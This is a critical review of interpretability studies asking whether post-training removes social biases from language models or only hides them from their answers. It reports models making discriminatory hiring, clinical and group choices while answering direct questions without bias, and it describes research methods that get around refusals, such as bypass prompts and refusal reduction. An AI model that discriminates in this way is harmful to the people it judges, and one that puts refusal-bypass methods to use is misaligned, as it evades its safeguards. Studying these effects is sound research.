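# Probing Language Models for Values and Biases That Their Answers Do Not Show

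## How a model's answers and its internal representations can differ

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Its developers train it on a large amount of text and then train it again to give fair and harmless answers. Researchers probe a model for values and biases to learn whether the second round of training changed only its answers or also the computation that produces them. They record the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, search them for signs of a bias or preference, and compare what they find with what the model writes.

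GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement "women are bad at managing people" when asked about it directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and seven other models indirectly, by telling them to write one of two names, Julia or Ben, after each word in a list that included words such as "wedding" and "office". The models tended to put women's names with home and men's names with work. When asked to divide two workshops between a young married couple called Julia and Ben, GPT-4 also tended to have Julia lead the one on weddings and Ben the one on management.

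The evidence in this case comes only from the model's outputs. It shows that a model can answer direct questions without showing bias and still have a stereotyped association. It does not show what happens in the model's internal computation, including where the association is located and whether training weakened it or only changed the answers to direct questions.

### Activations, layers and training

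A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. No layer starts afresh. Each one reads a running vector, works out an update (partly from the vectors of earlier tokens) and adds it:

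new vector = old vector + update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. These scores determine each token's probability.

An activation in a model of this size holds thousands of numbers, while the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on the difference between two logits. Much can therefore vary inside the model without changing the answer, and this need not involve deception. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes an example with no social content, in which a model's activations encode which of two things causes the other, but its Yes/No answers do not reflect this.

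Pretraining, the first round of training, produces a base model, which does little besides predict text. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions and meet standards of conduct, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Because a base model and its post-trained version share the same pretraining, comparing them isolates the effect of post-training. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Aligned but Blind* and found that post-training had changed how the model represents words for race. Surface alignment means that a model's outputs meet the intended standard in the settings tested, whatever its activations encode.

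### Values, preferences and biases

Researchers use these terms without implying that a model has feelings or convictions. A value is a general priority, such as benevolence or security, that favours some options over others across many situations. A preference is a ranking of particular options. A model's stated preferences are the ones it reports when asked, while its revealed preferences are the ones implied by its choices between options. Researchers can use many such choices to fit a utility, which assigns a number to each option so that the differences between the numbers predict which option the model picks. Both kinds of preference may shift with the persona, the character that a model adopts by default or on instruction.

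"Bias" has two meanings in this literature. Bai and colleagues follow social psychology and use it to mean a stereotypical association. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, use a stricter, causal definition. They call a model biased when an irrelevant attribute influences its internal reasoning about a person's capabilities. An attribute is irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate when profession and education are held constant. They count gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant and education as relevant.

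A model's activations for "man" and "woman" must differ somewhere, or the model could not choose the right pronoun. Under the causal definition, such a difference is a representational bias only when it affects a judgement that it should not affect, such as an estimate of competence.

Explicit bias appears in answers to direct questions about a group, and implicit bias in answers to indirect tasks such as the word lists. The term "implicit" comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and a computer measures how much faster they respond when a stereotyped pair shares a key. Psychologists long interpreted the scores as measures of hidden personal attitudes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe growing support for the view that the scores reflect regularities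 people absorb from their surroundings, whatever they believe. This view applies more easily to language models because they learn from which words occur together. Fuentes and Mueller also call biases in activations "implicit", but separate terms are safer because a lopsided word list is behaviour, unlike a difference between activations.

### Reading and changing activations

Most of the tools rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector in the space of activations, and that an activation lies further along the direction the more strongly the concept is present. The cheapest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Fuentes and Mueller wanted one for the expertise of the user. They collected sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and others such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", ran both sets through the model,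 and computed a difference-in-means vector:

v = (mean activation on expert sentences) − (mean activation on novice sentences)

The projection of any new activation h then measures how far it lies along v. It is the dot product of h with v after division by the length of v, written ‖v‖:

projection = h · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Two prompts, identical except for one word about the user's gender, produce the activations (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their projections are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the direction stands for expertise, the model represents the first user as more expert. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted on its own. The gap of 0.6 between the scores can be, but only by comparing it with how much such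 scores ordinarily vary.

A linear probe finds its direction by fitting. It takes activations with known labels, say expert and novice, and adjusts a weight vector w and an offset b until

p = σ(w · h + b)

predicts the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on examples that the probe has not met shows how well a weighted sum can recover the label. The fitting gives a probe more power than a subtraction of means has, and also more chances to latch on to something irrelevant that happens to separate the examples.

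Probes and projections leave the model as it is. Three other tools change an activation in the middle of a run and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction,

h′ = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength and its sign the way. Steering towards expertise, Fuentes and Mueller found, raised the reading level of a model's answers, and steering away lowered it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. Sun and colleagues asked a model whether a masked word referred to race or to colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then ran the same prompt again, replacing the masked word's activation with one for "black" or "white" from a word-association task. The change in the two probabilities indicated whether the substituted activation represented race or colour.

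Concept erasure takes a component out. With u as the direction at length 1,

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

after which every activation has a projection of zero on u. Fuller versions remove several directions at once.

These tools can give different results in the two-number model. If its later layers use only the second number of the activation, both prompts lead to the same output, 1, although their projections differ. Steering (1, 1) along the direction with α = 1 gives (1.6, 1.8) and changes the output from 1 to 1.8, so the direction affects the output. But patching (2, 1) in place of (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, because the two prompts differ only in the first number. A successful steering experiment therefore does not establish that a difference between real prompts along that direction affects the answer.

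Erasing the expertise direction turns the two activations into (0.8, −0.6) and (0.16, −0.12). Both now project to zero on that direction, but they still differ, so a newly trained probe would separate them. Erasure also creates a disparity in the output, because the second numbers were equal before and are now different.

### What a probe finds and what the model uses

High probe accuracy shows at most that information can be decoded from the activations, and it may result from a shortcut. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words occur, so researchers run control tasks that assign random labels to words. A probe that learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones reveals little about the model.

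A probe can show that a model's representations contain information, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the representations. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues did this with a method called amnesic probing. They found the direction in which a probe could read a property, erased it, and measured how much worse the model did at its own task. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much erasing it hurt the model's performance.

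In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model that had been told to answer deceptively. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features common to both rankings flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The contrast was weaker on statements not used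 in the ranking, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The study covers one probe on one model, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for others, but the ordering held in every repetition.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations belonging to the objects, but patching those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks or ignores information.

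Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a probe is accurate but intervention has little effect. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats this combination as a sign that the probe has picked up a confound in the dataset. Results from image models suggest another possibility, that the information is present but the model no longer uses it.

### From word embeddings to chat models

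The suspicion that debiasing might be superficial is older than chat models. Word embeddings, an earlier technique, give each word a single fixed vector. In the version that Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains, each word is a point in a space of 300 dimensions and words of similar meaning lie close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned the Implicit Association Test into a measurement on such vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, say career words and family words, the test computes

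s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B),

where the cosine of two vectors is their dot product after both have been scaled to length 1. The test averages s over one set of target words, such as men's names, subtracts the average over another, such as women's names, and divides by the standard deviation of s over all the targets. A shuffling of the targets between the two sets shows how often chance would yield as large a gap. With vectors from a standard collection of web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases known from human subjects. The size of the scores calls for caution: *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

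Other researchers tried to remove gender bias from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) defined a word's gender bias as its projection on the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and set that projection to zero for words whose definitions don't specify a gender. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings, called GN-GloVe, to concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users could drop. Both methods reduced bias as measured by the projection.

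Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender structure in word embeddings survived debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5 per cent accuracy for Bolukbasi's embeddings, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing, and with 85.6 per cent accuracy for GN-GloVe, compared with 100 per cent before. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 and 96.5 per cent accuracy, respectively. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

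As in the two-number example, the erasure removed the difference along one direction but left it intact elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They picked the most biased words, where the structure is strongest, and did not test a system that uses the embeddings to make decisions. Their warning that a résumé-screening program could exploit the remaining structure is plausible, but their evidence shows only that the structure can be recovered.

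Many companies give outsiders no access to their chat models' vectors, so Bai and colleagues built a test that uses only prompts. For each of two word sets, they take the share of words that the model pairs with the stereotyped group. They add the two shares and subtract 1, so a score of 1 is a complete stereotype, 0 is balance and −1 is a complete reversal. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after fourteen school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five of the seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In a run on race, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed a consistent bias. But on a standard benchmark, GPT-4 had correctly answered that there was not enough information in 98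 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the word lists predict decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 for each one-unit increase in the association score. The design may partly explain this link, since the model's word list was already in its context when it made the decision, and Bai and colleagues note that the decision task mirrors the association test. They also compared the word lists with an embedding test. They had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used two separate OpenAI embedding models as stand-ins and found a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. The behavioural and embedding measures therefore overlap but are not interchangeable, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not provide a mechanism.

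A later study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested clinical decisions and found a discriminatory pattern in about 66 per cent of valid choices. Apsel and Jones reran the word lists on newer models, for fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier test. When the models answered without writing out reasoning first, their average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Claude's weights were the same in both conditions, so an association score is not a fixed property of a model, and a low score does not show that the association has gone.

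### Four explanations of equal answers and unequal activations

Suppose researchers find that prompts differing only in the user's race or gender produce different projections on a direction for competence, but the model gives the same answers. Four explanations are consistent with this result.

The model may encode the bias but not use it. Pretraining leaves many associations in the activations, and later layers need not use all of them for every task. The two-number model is an example, and patching would not change its answers. However, a negative patching result covers only the layers, tokens and tasks that the researchers tried. Information that the model does not use to answer a question about careers might affect its answer to a question about loans.

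Alternatively, the model uses the bias, but post-training blocks its expression in the settings tested. The bias should then appear in its answers under other conditions, such as an indirect question, an unusual prompt or further training. GPT-4's behaviour seems to fit this explanation, since Bai and colleagues found less bias when it judged one candidate alone than when it had to divide two roles between two people. But comparing two people may involve a different computation from judging one, in which case post-training did not block anything.

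A bias may also affect the answer too weakly for the test to detect. Suppose the logit for "Yes" exceeds the logit for "No" by 2.0 for one group and by 1.7 for the other. If the model always prints the likelier word, it prints "Yes" for both groups, however often the prompt is repeated. If it samples its answer according to the probabilities, it prints "Yes" 88.1 per cent of the time for one group and 84.6 per cent for the other, and a conventional test would need roughly 1,500 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reading the logits directly avoids much of this problem. A yes-or-no tally that finds "no difference" deserves little weight unless it is reported with the size of the smallest difference it could have detected.

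The result could also be an artefact, because the direction taken to represent competence may not represent it at all. Sentences by experts and novices differ in tense, confidence and vocabulary as well as in expertise, and a vector built from their difference contains some of each. A gap between two groups on this vector could therefore reflect only how common certain words are. Checks against this include control tasks, fresh wording, and testing whether the score changes with things that should affect it, such as a relevant profession.

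More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A probe's reading may be partly an artefact and partly real, and a real difference may affect the model's answers in one task but not in another. All four explanations differ from successful debiasing because the unequal activations remain. If training had removed the bias, the model would still distinguish men from women, but gender would no longer shift its estimate of competence, and the gap found in the base model would have closed. A closed gap along the old direction is not enough to show that the bias is gone, because post-training may have moved the information elsewhere, just as debiasing left it elsewhere in the word embeddings. Researchers therefore have to fit new probes to the post-trained model, preferably including some that can draw curved boundaries, as Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could. Because a probe can miss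 information that the model uses, they also have to intervene on the model's activations and test whether the attribute still affects the answer.

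## The view that post-training hides biases without removing them

On this view, a model learns stereotyped associations in pretraining and keeps them through post-training, which mainly teaches it when to decline a question and how to word a neutral answer. Tests based only on answers would then overstate how fair the model is, because the associations would still be in its activations and could affect its behaviour wherever nothing prompts it to decline.

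The idea draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which proposes that a model learns its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training adds little beyond a style of response. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, apply the hypothesis to refusals. Earlier work had suggested that post-training adds refusal as a fairly self-contained component. If so, they reason, the information the model refuses to give stays largely intact, and the model may draw on it in a conversation that triggers no refusal. In their example, a user mentions an occupation and asks what to study. A model that associates the occupation with low intelligence might recommend an undemanding subject without stating the association.

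Fully defending the view requires showing that the associations are still encoded, that the base model already had them, and that they still influence what the model does. There is much better evidence that something is encoded than that it influences ordinary answers.

### Preferences in models that decline to answer

Tang, Zhang and colleagues made an early case for this view in *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023). They studied questions that aligned models decline to answer, such as whether African Americans or Caucasians are "more positive". They trained a probe on harmless comparisons and then applied it to those a model declines to make.

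The probe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking items by the outcomes of paired comparisons. Let h_a and h_b be the activations of two words, a and b, in the same prompt. The probe gives each word a score, w · h, and treats e raised to that score as the word's strength. The probability of preferring a to b is a's share of the combined strength:

P(a over b) = e^(w·h_a) / (e^(w·h_a) + e^(w·h_b))

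Dividing the top and bottom by e^(w·h_a) leaves

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h_a − h_b))) = σ(w · (h_a − h_b)).

This is an ordinary linear probe applied to the difference between two activations. If the words score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out, which helps when both words belong to the same category, such as country names. Training finds the w that maximizes the probability of a list of known preferences.

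Tang and colleagues trained probes on three lists: 50 moral and 50 immoral actions, 150 pleasant and 150 unpleasant emotions, and 500 pairs of whole numbers, with the larger number in each pair treated as more positive. They tested thirteen models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For seven models, from the LLaMA 2, CodeLLaMA and Mistral families, they used each model's own answers as the training labels. The other six did not answer consistently enough, so they took the labels from the human-made lists.

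On held-out pairs, the probes beat the Word Embedding Association Test by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by 7.9 points on pairs of numbers. The embedding test compares each word with two fixed groups, but a number like six fits neither, since it is larger than one and smaller than ten. A probe that works on pairs avoids this problem. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, averaging 95 per cent in layers between 30 and 60 per cent of the way through and 84 per cent elsewhere. A probe trained on one list was also 93 per cent accurate on the others, and the argument depends on this kind of transfer.

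Tang and colleagues then applied the middle-layer probes to pairs of countries, ideologies, religious groups and job titles. Every prompt told the model not to be prejudiced and asked which of two phrases was more positive. A group's win rate is the share of pairs in which the probe gives its member the higher probability, so 50 per cent is neutral. The table gives win rates for six of the models. The last column gives the average distance from 50 per cent across all the tests, including those on religion.

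| Model | West over East | Europe over Africa | Left over right | Libertarian over authoritarian | "Female" over "male" job titles | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 65.6 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 56.6 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 61.1 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 55.0 | 12.8 |
| WizardVicuna 13B | 62.2 | 56.1 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| WizardVicuna 13B, uncensored | 61.3 | 47.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 53.2 | 8.6 |
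| GPT-J 6B | 48.0 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 63.3 | 57.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, trained further on 4chan | 62.4 | 67.3 | 44.7 | 68.1 | 46.0 | 9.7 |

All thirteen models leaned libertarian and twelve leaned left. Islam did not come first among the three religions in any model. By win rate, eleven models favoured Western over Eastern countries and ten favoured European over African ones, which agrees with the paper's abstract and introduction. The paper's discussion of nationality contradicts these figures, stating that all thirteen favoured Western over Eastern countries and that twelve favoured African over European ones.

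Tang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not remove bias from a model's internals. The best evidence is a pair of WizardVicuna models, one with safety training and one without, which are about equally far from neutral. GPT-J, which had no instruction tuning, also falls within the range of the tuned models. If learning to refuse had erased these preferences, the untuned and uncensored models should have been further from neutral than the rest. But the comparison rests on very few models, and GPT-J is a different model from those it serves as a baseline for. Further training on posts from a far-right 4chan board also lowered GPT-J's win rate for left-wing ideologies from 71 to 45 per cent. Later training can therefore shift these representations a good deal, and researchers have to measure whether a given kind of post-training does so.

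The win rates also look more precise than they are. The nationality test pairs 57 Eastern with 138 Western countries, and the significance test treats each of the 7,866 pairs as a separate observation, even though they all come from the same 195 names. A few countries with unusual activations can shift hundreds of pairs. A win rate also leaves out margins, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

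When the probe compares Italy with Ethiopia, it may be measuring associations rather than preferences. It learned to separate kindness from theft, joy from panic, and large numbers from small ones. A country's name might score well because English text mentions it in prosperous or familiar contexts. Such an association is a stereotype in one sense of the word, but "preference" suggests something closer to a judgment. The job titles are the cleanest test. The probe reads the last token of a phrase, and "female CEO" and "male CEO" end in the same word, so differences between job words can't explain the result. Ten of the thirteen models leaned towards "female" on that test, which is not the prejudice that safety training is meant to suppress. Tang and colleagues suggest that Western media link women with positive emotions such as empathy.

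### Probes carried over from the base model

Testing whether biases persist through post-training requires comparing a model with its base version. Shrivastava and Holtzman compared the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B with their base models. They asked for numbers that a chat model might refuse to give, such as the average IQ in a country, the share of people in an occupation with a criminal record, or the share of a politician's statements that are lies. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. When asked directly, the chat models refused 63 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then obtained answers with prompts that got around the refusals.

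In a separate run they gave the model only the phrase "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and recorded the activation at the last token. A linear probe had to predict the model's numerical answer from that activation. They fitted it by choosing the w that minimises

Σ (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the answer and λ penalises large weights. The penalty is needed because an activation has thousands of numbers and there are only 222 countries. The prompt mentions neither IQ nor crime, so if the probe succeeds, naming the occupation is enough to bring information related to the answer into the activations.

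The probe often predicted the model's answers well. The correlation between its predictions and those answers exceeded 0.8 for a country's average IQ. For occupations, most correlations in Gemma-2-9B were around 0.7 and some passed 0.9, but they were lower in the two smaller models. Correlations were weaker throughout for political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman report results from the best layer for each attribute, which inflates the figures somewhat.

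The transfer experiment bears most directly on the hiding view. Probes trained on the base models' activations and answers were applied unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat model's answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. This is a stricter test than training a new probe for each model, because the same weights have to pick out the same information in both. A new probe could succeed even if post-training had moved the information elsewhere. Transfer was poor for many attributes of leaders and invented people, though the chat model's own probes often did badly there too. The paper's claim that the probes "sometimes" transfer is about right.

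It is less clear how much of this concerns bias. Many of the attributes, including population, infant mortality and income, are matters of fact. A model that has learned what share of nurses are women has learned a statistic, which is not in itself a representational bias. Refusal rates also varied by attribute. Gemma-2-9B refused 80 per cent of the questions about the IQ of an occupation but only 10 per cent of those about the share of women in it, and it never refused to estimate an occupation's income. Base models may refuse as well, as Kissane and colleagues argued in *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), though Shrivastava and Holtzman assume that they do not.

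A probe may also predict an answer from information about something else. If a model's guesses about national IQ follow wealth or region, a direction for wealth would predict them well even if the model had no stored estimate of IQ. Some of the researchers' own results suggest that the model improvises its answers. When they took activations from the prompts that had produced the answers, instead of from the neutral sentence, one style of prompt raised the correlation by more than 0.1 for nearly every attribute. They acknowledge that the model may be making up part of its answer in response to the prompt, but still conclude that such prompts bring out latent "beliefs" (their quotation marks), because probes on the neutral sentence do so well.

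To test whether the chat models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare two countries, occupations or leaders on an attribute, for up to 15,000 random pairs per type. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, this time giving each item its own score without using activations. They then compared the resulting ranking with the probe's predictions. For occupations in Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both IQ and the share of women.

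The abstract calls this information "actively used", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that two ways of asking a model about the same attribute give similar orderings, and that a probe trained on one predicts the other. Nobody changed the activations to see whether the ranking changed. The comparisons also relied on prompts that got around refusals, so they don't show that the association affects ordinary conversations. The body of the paper is more careful and describes this confidence as preliminary. Its example of the user seeking advice on what to study is hypothetical.

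### The user's expertise and the hiring task

Fuentes and Mueller did intervene, and they studied how a model represents the competence of the person it is answering, which is closer to the advice example. They drew the problem as a causal graph. A prompt has a question Q and a context C in which the user says something about themselves, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." Arrows run from Q and C to the expertise score E, which is the projection on the expertise vector at the last token, and from E to the written answer Y and its reading level L. Profession, education, and being an adult or a child can legitimately affect E, but an irrelevant attribute, such as race, can create a bias at E, at L, or at both.

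The reading level is the average of two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 0.1579 × (percentage of advanced words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

A word counts as advanced if it is not on a list of words that American fourth-graders know. The measure averaged 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7 on articles rewritten for English learners at three levels, so it does track difficulty.

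GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common occupations, ranging from apprentice to veteran level. Three chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question five times for each demographic group, giving 10,000 answers per group. As expected, users whose stated profession matched the question received higher expertise scores than users from unrelated fields in nearly every occupation. Adults also scored higher than children, and graduates higher than people without college, except in Gemma-2-2B.

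Gemma-2-2B also gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users and low scores to White men. Reading levels hardly varied with race or gender. The hiding view predicts this pattern, and Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate what a model encodes.

The claim has problems, some of them in the paper itself. In the caption to the main plot of these scores, the authors "do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics." But in the text beside it they describe representational biases across models, and in the introduction they call the effect of demographic information significant. The caption may refer only to the reading levels, which are in the same plot, but this isn't specified. No table gives the group means on this task, so a reader has little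 evidence to settle the question. According to the text, the gaps between groups also shrink once the user names a profession, but according to the caption the opposite often happens in Gemma-2-9B.

The direction of the differences also matters, because a model that represents White men as the least expert users has not simply kept the familiar stereotype from its training text. It could have an opposite bias, possibly one that post-training introduced, or the vector could represent something other than expertise. Fuentes and Mueller derived vectors for other workplace qualities in the same way, and most were very similar to the expertise vector. The vector for "experience" was an exception, which is odd if the expertise vector represents expertise.

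Socioeconomic bias is visible in the models' answers, which are more complex for high-income users than for low-income users. A comparison with the base models, in an appendix, shows that instruction tuning mostly preserved the groups' order on the expertise score, which supports the view that biases persist through post-training. But the income gap in reading level appeared only after tuning, so post-training produced this bias in behaviour rather than hiding it.

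The hiring task was meant to show that the expertise vector matters in other settings. The researchers took 111 résumés for an IT job and gave each one Black and White, male and female names. The model had to answer Yes or No. They steered it with the general expertise vector and with a second vector, built from pairs of résumés that did or did not suit the advertised job. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

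| Model | Vector | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | General expertise | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hiring | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General expertise | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hiring | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | General expertise | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hiring | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

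Steering clearly changes decisions, though in Gemma-2-9B the general vector shifts them only downwards. The result for the hiring vector partly follows from how Fuentes and Mueller selected it. They chose the layer and token position at which it most favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 of the IT prompts.

Without steering, accepted candidates in the Gemma models scored only slightly higher on expertise than rejected ones, 67.5 against 67.1 in the larger model. In Llama-3-8B, the rejected candidates often scored higher. The paper suggests that Llama relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. Yet steering Llama away from expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half, while steering it away from collaboration cut the rate only from 95 to 85 per cent. Llama-3-8B therefore resembles the two-number model, where steering along a direction has a large effect even though natural differences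 along it do not predict the output.

The hiring task also revealed no internal difference between groups that could have affected decisions. Hiring rates for the four combinations of race and gender ranged from 46.8 to 50.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, from 76.6 to 80.2 in Gemma-2-9B and from 94.6 to 95.5 in Llama-3-8B. With 111 résumés per group, the intervals around the Gemma-2-2B figures extend about nine points either way, so the test could have missed a modest disparity. A more serious problem for the argument is that the appendix reports no significant difference in expertise scores on either vector. It therefore does not support the main text's conclusion that internal signals differ across demographics in the hiring task while behaviour does not.

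Fuentes and Mueller have good evidence for a direction that responds to a user's stated profession and changes answers when used for steering. They have suggestive evidence that demographic details shift the score in the question task, though how much and which way depend on the model. They do not have evidence that this shift comes from a stereotype learned in pretraining that still affects decisions, as it would have to in order to support the hiding view.

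### Group preferences once models stop refusing

If refusals hide a model's preference, reducing refusals should reveal that preference in its answers. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, tested this with the Silenced Bias Benchmark, a set of 4,800 questions that ask a model to pick one of ten groups. The questions pair 30 descriptions, such as "a strong job candidate" or "a healthcare scammer", with 16 categories, including nationality, religion and body type, and each pairing has ten wordings. The researchers put the questions to ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, first as released and then with refusals reduced.

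As released, the models mostly declined to answer. Llama-2-13B gave a valid answer to 18 per cent of the questions and Qwen-14B to 13 per cent. With refusals reduced, the figures rose to 99 and 94 per cent, counting a question as answered if any of the repeated runs named exactly one group. The answers were spread very unevenly across groups. Llama-3.1-8B named Americans as the strong job candidates in about 91 per cent of cases and Black people as the likeliest to reoffend in about 56 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from an even split. Qwen-14B chose overweight people for most of the negative descriptions.

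Himelstein and colleagues summarise such results with the demographic-parity difference, which is the share of the most-chosen group minus the share of the least-chosen. They also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split,

Σ p(g) × log(p(g) / 0.1),

where p(g) is the share of answers naming group g. It is zero when every group has 10 per cent and grows as the answers concentrate. All ten models departed significantly from an even split, with no consistent relation to size or version.

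The paper treats these preferences as ones the models already had, but the answers could have other sources. Each question forces a choice among ten groups, when the sensible reply is that nationality is no guide to who commits fraud. Suppose a model gives ten options the same logit, except for one that is higher by 0.1. Sampling according to the probabilities would pick that option 10.9 per cent of the time, but always choosing the most likely option would pick it every time. A lopsided tally can therefore come from a very slight preference, and the percentages do not measure its strength.

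An even split is also a debatable standard, because some groups are larger than others and an informed guess would not be uniform for some combinations of description and category. A model forced to choose a nationality might also favour "American" whatever the description, because the word is far more common in English text than the names of most other nationalities. A statistical test against uniformity would count either effect as bias.

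Himelstein and colleagues shuffled the order of the options to rule out a habit of choosing the first one, and used ten wordings to guard against an oddity of phrasing. Neither step changes the names of the groups, so neither controls for how common those names are. The neutral descriptions, which make up ten of the 30, come closer. A model that picks Americans for "a person who drinks water" as well as for the job candidates is showing familiarity and no particular esteem. Subtracting a group's share on neutral descriptions from its share on positive or negative ones would correct for this. The paper instead reports the overall disparity for each type of description, which does not show whether the same groups are picked most often in each. The body-type result for Qwen-14B is harder to explain by word frequency alone, because the list also included the common words "tall", "short" and "attractive".

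Reducing refusals might itself create the preferences. To test this, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on BBQ, a standard bias benchmark, before and after the intervention. The bias scores barely changed, going from −1.15 to −0.48 for race and from 15.5 to 15.1 for physical appearance. But the refusal rate on the ambiguous questions also barely changed, from 73 to 69 per cent, so the test is weak evidence about what a larger reduction would do. When the researchers removed the option to answer "unknown", the modified model refused only 37 per cent of the time and stronger biases appeared. The original model still refused 69 per cent of the time under that condition, so it gave far fewer answers to compare with.

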